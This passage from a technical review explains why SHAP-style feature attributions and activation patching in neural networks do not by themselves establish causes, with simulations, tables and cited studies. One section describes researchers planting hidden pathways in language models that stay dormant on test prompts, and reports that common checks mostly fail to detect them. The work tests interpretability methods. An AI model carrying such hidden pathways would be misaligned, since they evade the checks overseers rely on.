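The cc-Shapley scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the patient with the small breakfast, they add up to 0.29, while the prediction is 0.66 above average. They also aren't causal effects, as the score for glucose shows. Confounding remains too. In the subscription example, if discount and product need were the only features, discount would join first in half the orders, and in those orders its contribution would be its association with renewal, without adjusting for product need. So cc-Shapley removes collider bias,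 but a nonzero score still doesn't identify a cause.

Martin and Haufe tried cc-Shapley on three more problems. In the first, a simulated patient skips breakfast, and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). In the simulation, the probability of diabetes rises with BMI, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. Conditional Shapley values nevertheless gave high BMI negative scores, because both blood measurements are colliders between BMI and diabetes. Under cc-Shapley, a BMI of 35 scores about +0.14, the difference between 27% and the average risk. This score matches a real effect, because nothing in the simulation confounds BMI with diabetes.

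They then generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and an outcome. In each, they compared one feature's regression coefficient before and after a second feature entered the analysis. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting its value left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm learned the causal graphs from the data, but it relies on linear relations and noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, and the simulated systems had both.

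The third problem used real measurements of proteins in cells, with a causal graph from earlier research. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA. Another protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA when considered alone. PKC's conditional scores were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley scores kept the slight positive association. Nobody knows the correct scores for these data, so agreement with the single-feature association is the only evidence that cc-Shapley did better.

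The method takes a lot of computation because it requires training two models for each feature and context. For 20 features, that could mean about 21 million models. The analyst also needs a correct causal graph with no hidden common causes. Each feature must mean the same thing in every case, so the method doesn't work on the pixels of a photograph.

### A renewal model with three misleading features at the top

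In their 2021 simulation of 10,000 subscribers, Dillon and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on eight features to predict renewals. The three with the largest average SHAP scores were discount, advertising spend and bugs reported, and all three were misleading about what would make customers renew. A company that wants more renewals would probably start with these features because they matter most to the model.

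| Feature | Relation to renewal in the SHAP plots | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | None |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Interactions get part of the credit |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None | Usage and recent upgrades affect both |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Unmeasured product need affects both |
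| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Unmeasured product need affects both |

The result for bugs makes the least sense as advice, because an engineering team that followed the plot would add bugs to increase renewals. Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into and report more bugs, and they also renew more often. Running into a bug itself makes renewal slightly less likely.

The SHAP score for the economy matches its true effect because the economy varies independently of the other features and of everything unmeasured. The score for sales calls is wrong but easy to correct. Sales calls increase interactions, so SHAP divides the credit between them when the model includes both features. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP plot was closer to the true effect.

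For advertising, they used double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one chosen feature:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the possible confounders, and subtract its predictions from the actual spending.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract its predictions from the actual renewals.
3. Test whether the leftovers from the first step predict those from the second.

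Suppose the first model predicts spending of 0.80 on a customer and the company spent 0.85. Usage and upgrades don't explain the leftover 0.05. If advertising worked, customers with positive leftovers would renew more often than the second model predicted. The test correctly found no evidence of an effect (a P-value of 0.85).

The same method failed for discounts, estimating a large negative effect. Product need wasn't in the data, so neither model could account for it. A customer with unusually little need gets a larger discount than the first model predicts and is less likely to renew than the second model predicts, so the two models' errors are still confounded. Giving some customers discounts at random would help, but adding more records wouldn't. Dillon and colleagues also list methods that use partial randomness, such as comparing customers just above and just below a cutoff for getting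 a discount.

They suggest that an analyst who is unsure whether to control for a feature is generally safer controlling for it, because leaving out a confounder tends to make effects appear that don't exist. The breakfast example is an exception, because someone who used double machine learning and controlled for glucose would wrongly conclude that carbohydrates prevent diabetes. Their first step excludes features that the chosen feature affects, which would rule out glucose, but the analyst has to know that carbohydrates affect glucose and not the reverse.

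### When the model's response is a causal effect

The success with the economy is an instance of a more general result. If a model predicts the average outcome correctly, the marginal rule's value for a coalition is

v(S) = average over X_rest of E[Y | x_S, X_rest]

Zhao and Hastie point out that this is also Pearl's backdoor adjustment formula, which gives the effect of setting X_S on the real outcome. They were writing about partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one or more features, but the calculation is the same. The formula gives the causal effect if two conditions hold:

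- The features in S don't affect any of the other features.
- The other features block every backdoor path from S to the outcome.

Discount fails the second condition because of product need, and sales calls fail the first because of interactions. Advertising passes both. Its only causes in the simulation are usage and recent upgrades, which are both inputs to the model, so a perfect predictor would ignore advertising. The fitted model used it anyway, because the software favours simple models and advertising summarizes several real causes. So having the correct causal graph isn't enough if the model is only approximately correct.

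Zhao and Hastie apply the conditions to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution affects none of the other recorded features, such as crime and distance from the city centre, and that those features block all the backdoor paths. Under these assumptions, the plots suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. They caution that the drop could also come from confounding that the features don't capture.

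A plot for one feature needs the conditions to hold only for that feature. A Shapley value averages over many coalitions of features, and all of them measure effects on the outcome only if no feature affects any other. The model must also be accurate for every input the software fills in, including combinations absent from the data. Few datasets come close to meeting these requirements.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask for less. They want to know only which features are direct causes of the outcome. Their measure switches a yes/no feature from 0 to 1 in the model, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that the average is nonzero exactly for the direct causes if:

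- The data include all the relevant variables.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the true probabilities exactly.
- Every dependence in the causal graph shows up in the data, so no two effects happen to cancel.

This is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another. A biologist, for example, may be confident that genes affect a protein and not the reverse, but know little about how the genes affect each other.

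The result is weaker when some causes are hidden, because the measure may then also pick out proxies, meaning features that a hidden cause affects. Cheng and colleagues accept proxies as substitutes for the cause. Accepting them seems fine for checking whether a model relies on sensible information, but not for choosing an action. In the renewal simulation, bugs reported is a proxy for product need, so picking it out would count as a success.

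Suppressors can also appear, because a feature that affects a proxy helps the model use that proxy, as breakfast does with glucose. Cheng and colleagues show that testing whether each feature on its own is associated with the outcome removes suppressors. The test does not remove one kind of false cause, which involves chains of colliders and hidden variables, but this kind was uncommon in their random graphs.

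In simulations with 40 to 80 variables, they compared the features their measure picked with the true direct causes. Agreement was above 90% when the data included every variable. It was roughly 84% to 99% when some variables were hidden but every hidden direct cause had a proxy or an observed cause of its own. When the outcome had hidden causes with neither, agreement fell to between 69% and 86%. The formula they print for agreement can't give a figure below 100%, so they presumably measured the share of true causes found, which would ignore any features wrongly picked as causes.

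High accuracy doesn't guarantee the third condition. On data from a simulated insurance network, a logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of damage to a car with 98.6% accuracy. The direct causes of that cost were the damage, the car's value and theft. In the logistic regression, the six largest effects were all for damage or theft. In the random forest, accident severity ranked fourth and fifth, although it isn't a direct cause.

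### Causal readings in published research

Researchers have rarely counted how often published papers treat the scores as causal, and the available evidence is indirect. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviews 76 studies from 2017 to mid-2023, 63 of which used SHAP. It reports, without giving an exact number, that most of the studies emphasized explanation methods for causal reasoning, especially about COVID-19 when doctors still knew little about the disease.

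*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) looks for a related mistake in business research that used SHAP or LIME. It classes a paper as controversial if the paper clearly inferred "this feature is related to the outcome" from "this feature affects the prediction". The review is explicitly not about causality, so a paper can be classed as controversial without calling the relation causal.

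The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* covers 59 studies that trained models on labelled cases. Of these studies, 22 scored their features and 25 checked whether their findings were biologically plausible, for instance by comparing them with known pathways, but only two examined the biology in outside data. Even a successful check in outside data would show that an association recurs, not that it is causal.

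*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found explanations in 64 studies of sepsis in intensive care. The top features often included the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give these drugs to the sickest patients, so a high dose can predict death even if the drug is keeping the patient alive. A helpful treatment can therefore look harmful, which is the reverse of the asthma problem, and here too the list of features looks medically sensible.

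Some researchers try to meet the conditions before making a causal claim. *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*, a 2025 study of lung nodules, converts patients' records into statistically independent sources. It then uses SHAP scores to calculate what it calls each source's causal effect on whether a nodule is malignant, and compares the top 20 sources with a reference list of causes. Independence stops the sources from sharing credit, as with the regional economy, but it doesn't rule out an unmeasured cause of both a source and the cancer, or a source that is an effect of the cancer.

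This kind of overstatement isn't unique to SHAP. According to Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), researchers analysed 194,631 articles that used data from a single point in time, which generally can't support direct causal claims. On average, 46% used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual figure rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. In an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often took such abstracts as causal evidence.

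A disclaimer may not undo that impression. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a 2026 study of brain haemorrhage, warns that SHAP "does not infer causality", but the warning appears in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", which also includes a causal graph of hypothesized pathways.

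## Do interventions inside a neural network avoid the problem?

Language models take in words and vision models take in pixels, and it's hard to draw a useful causal graph of how one pixel affects another, so researchers who study these models often look for causes inside the network instead. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each component of a layer produces numbers, called its activation, that later layers use. Some components are single neurons, and others are attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's. If a researcher overwrites one activation while the network runs and the output changes, the intervention caused the change.

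The causal graph here is the network itself, and its code specifies every arrow. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a researcher can also run the same sentence through the same network under any intervention, whereas a doctor can't observe how the same patient would have done on a different drug.

### Copying one activation between two prompts

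The usual method is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in step 1. The later layers then recalculate.
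4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3.

Networks give each possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is then

effect = (D patched − D Colosseum) / (D Eiffel Tower − D Colosseum)

Suppose D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after the patch. The effect is 6/8, so patching this one activation moves D three-quarters of the way from its Colosseum value to its Eiffel Tower value. Repeating the test for every component maps where the network handles the information.

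The method also works on vision models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies, and measures how each patch changes the logits for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain".

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into direct and indirect parts, much as Heskes and colleagues did for features. Vig and colleagues apply this analysis to the components of GPT-2, an early language model. They measure gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".

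| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional increase in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For any one component, there are two further effects:

- Indirect effect: keep the word "nurse", but give the component the activation it would have with "man".
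- Direct effect: change the word to "man", but hold the component at the activation it had with "nurse".

In 2020, Vig and colleagues found that 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the indirect effect of all 144 on a pronoun task. But on prompts like the one about the nurse, the indirect effects of individual neurons added up to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. So a component's effect can depend heavily on the state of the other components, just as a feature's contribution depends on the other features in its coalition.

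### Restoring a component or removing it

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If two components both carry "Paris" and later layers need only one of them, restoring either produces "Paris", but corrupting either alone changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that each individual restoration can flip a decision even when no individual removal does.

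An intervention can also miss a component that matters. If later layers need two components together, restoring only one leaves the output unchanged, even though it carries half of what they need. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, explains that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere, which would be wrong in this case.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in GPT-2 small. Their prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". One attention head copies the correct name to the output. Restoring it raised the logit difference between the names by 2.58, the most of any head. Corrupting it in an otherwise normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth.

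Both numbers are real effects. If we treat the head and the rest of the network as two players, the first number is the head's contribution when it joins first, and the second is its contribution when it joins last. The head's Shapley value would be the average of the two, about 1.43, which neither experiment produced. Reporting both numbers avoids the average, but a single ranking of components still depends on the direction of the patch.

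The two rankings were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium. The effect of corrupting groups of heads was even harder to predict. Corrupting the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the name task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the model towards the right name when the 26 are intact and towards the wrong name when the 26 are corrupted.

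### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value, so we again have to choose the replacement. Suppose an activation is always either 8 or 12, and later layers subtract 10 from it. In training, the result was always −2 or 2, but setting the activation to zero makes it −10. The mean activation, 10, is closer to the usual values but also never occurs. Taking the activation from a random prompt applies the marginal rule to components. It gives 8 or 12, but that value may be inconsistent with the other components' activations on the current prompt.

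Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a network. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion shows how much the network needs the component. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that changes the network's outputs least:

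a* = the value of a that minimizes the average difference between f(x with the component set to a) and f(x)

They prove that optimal ablation does the least damage on average of any replacement that carries no information about the current input. The table shows their results for GPT-2 small on the name task. Each percentage is the damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under the other method, for the median component.

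| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with the matched-prompt method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from a matched prompt with other names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, setting the activation to zero did nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. However, their method can underestimate a component's importance because they choose the constant using prompts from the task, so the constant can supply whatever those prompts have in common. For example, a component that only detects that the sentence calls for a name could look unimportant, since its activation would hardly vary across those prompts.

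The way researchers corrupt the prompt also affects the results. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the Eiffel Tower for another landmark with adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap. They suspected that noise breaks the network's normal mechanisms. In the name task, the heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they gave the two names almost equal attention (0.26 and 0.21). A swap kept the usual pattern with the names reversed. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended swaps, and compared the problem with the one Janzing and colleagues had studied in feature attribution.

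A year later, Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant. Restoring one group of five attention layers then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, while no such group recovered more than 20.2% with noise. But *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, reports that researchers often don't state which replacement they used.

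### Masked words and blanked-out pixels

Methods that score the words of a text face this problem at the input, because they often replace a word with a special mask symbol and measure the change in the output. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) considers a classifier that learns whether single words are positive or negative. Its training examples never contain the mask, so its output for a masked word depends largely on its starting values and the random seed.

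Suppose two copies of the classifier both give "great" a 0.95 chance of being positive, but the first gives the mask 0.5 and the second 0.9. The importance of "great" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues accept that each score correctly describes its own model, but they object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data.

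Their remedy is to add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but most of the words removed at random. In 2021, this made the classifiers up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on texts with missing words, while their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points. After this training, the choice of replacement made almost no difference. However, the scores explain the retrained model, so the remedy can't help someone who needs an explanation of a model already in use.

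Before the extra training, replacing words with plausible ones drawn from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best replacement method. Plausible words should be the most familiar to the classifier, but Hase and colleagues judged familiarity by accuracy, which can also fall when a new word changes what the sentence means. If "great" becomes "dull", for example, the classifier should change its answer, but the change counts as an error.

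Blanking out pixels raises the same difficulty. Sara Hooker and colleagues observed in 2019 that when a model does worse on an altered image, the cause could be the lost information or the unfamiliar input. They proposed retraining the model on the altered images, but that again means studying a different model.

### The expected answer by an unexpected route

Combining parts of a network's internal states from two ordinary prompts can produce an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. SHAP produces a never-married husband in the same way, by combining values from two real records.

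Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention all shifted internal states away from their natural distribution. Many claims still hold if the shift doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. In their small example, three units feed an output, and the network outputs "A" if their total is above zero. The researchers try to change a "B" to an "A" by adding the average difference between the two classes.

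| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First kind of B after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second kind of B after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works both times, but for the first kind of B it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the network's answers would wrongly conclude that the experiment had found how the network recognizes an A. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly says that the manipulation is causal, but that its success need not confirm an account of how the unmodified network computes.

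Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of how far the altered state was from natural ones failed to pick out the misleading successes. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural states. Liu and Chen's test keeps later neurons within their usual ranges and checks how much of the answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when just the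 combination of values was unusual.

Some researchers train an algorithm to search for the internal direction that produces the expected answer. On the "he" and "she" task, when a planted pathway pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on that pathway. The algorithm is trained only to find a direction that produces the expected answer, so its training doesn't favor the network's normal route.

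The results for unmodified models are more encouraging. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. But in the models with planted pathways, the same check caught no more than 2.6% of the cases where only the combination was unusual. The check therefore gives good evidence that misleading successes from out-of-range neurons are rare, but almost no evidence about those from unusual combinations.

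### What an internal effect supports

Patching supports a more detailed claim about the model than SHAP or LIME does, because it tests the steps between input and output. For example, a researcher can say that copying one activation changed a network's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", and anyone with the network can repeat the experiment. The result concerns one contrast between two real prompts, so it doesn't require averaging over hundreds of thousands of coalitions. But patching isn't causal in a stronger sense than SHAP's marginal rule, which also intervenes on the model.

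Claims about how a network generally works need more evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's effect varies a lot from one input to another, and that small changes in the data or settings can lead researchers to identify very different sets of components. An average over many prompts depends on which prompts the researcher chose, much as SHAP scores depend on the background data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) therefore treats the population of tests as part of the claim.

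Interventions inside a network do not show what causes what in the world. In the diabetes example, patching a component that encodes breakfast size could show that the network uses breakfast size to interpret the glucose reading, but not that a large breakfast prevents the disease.
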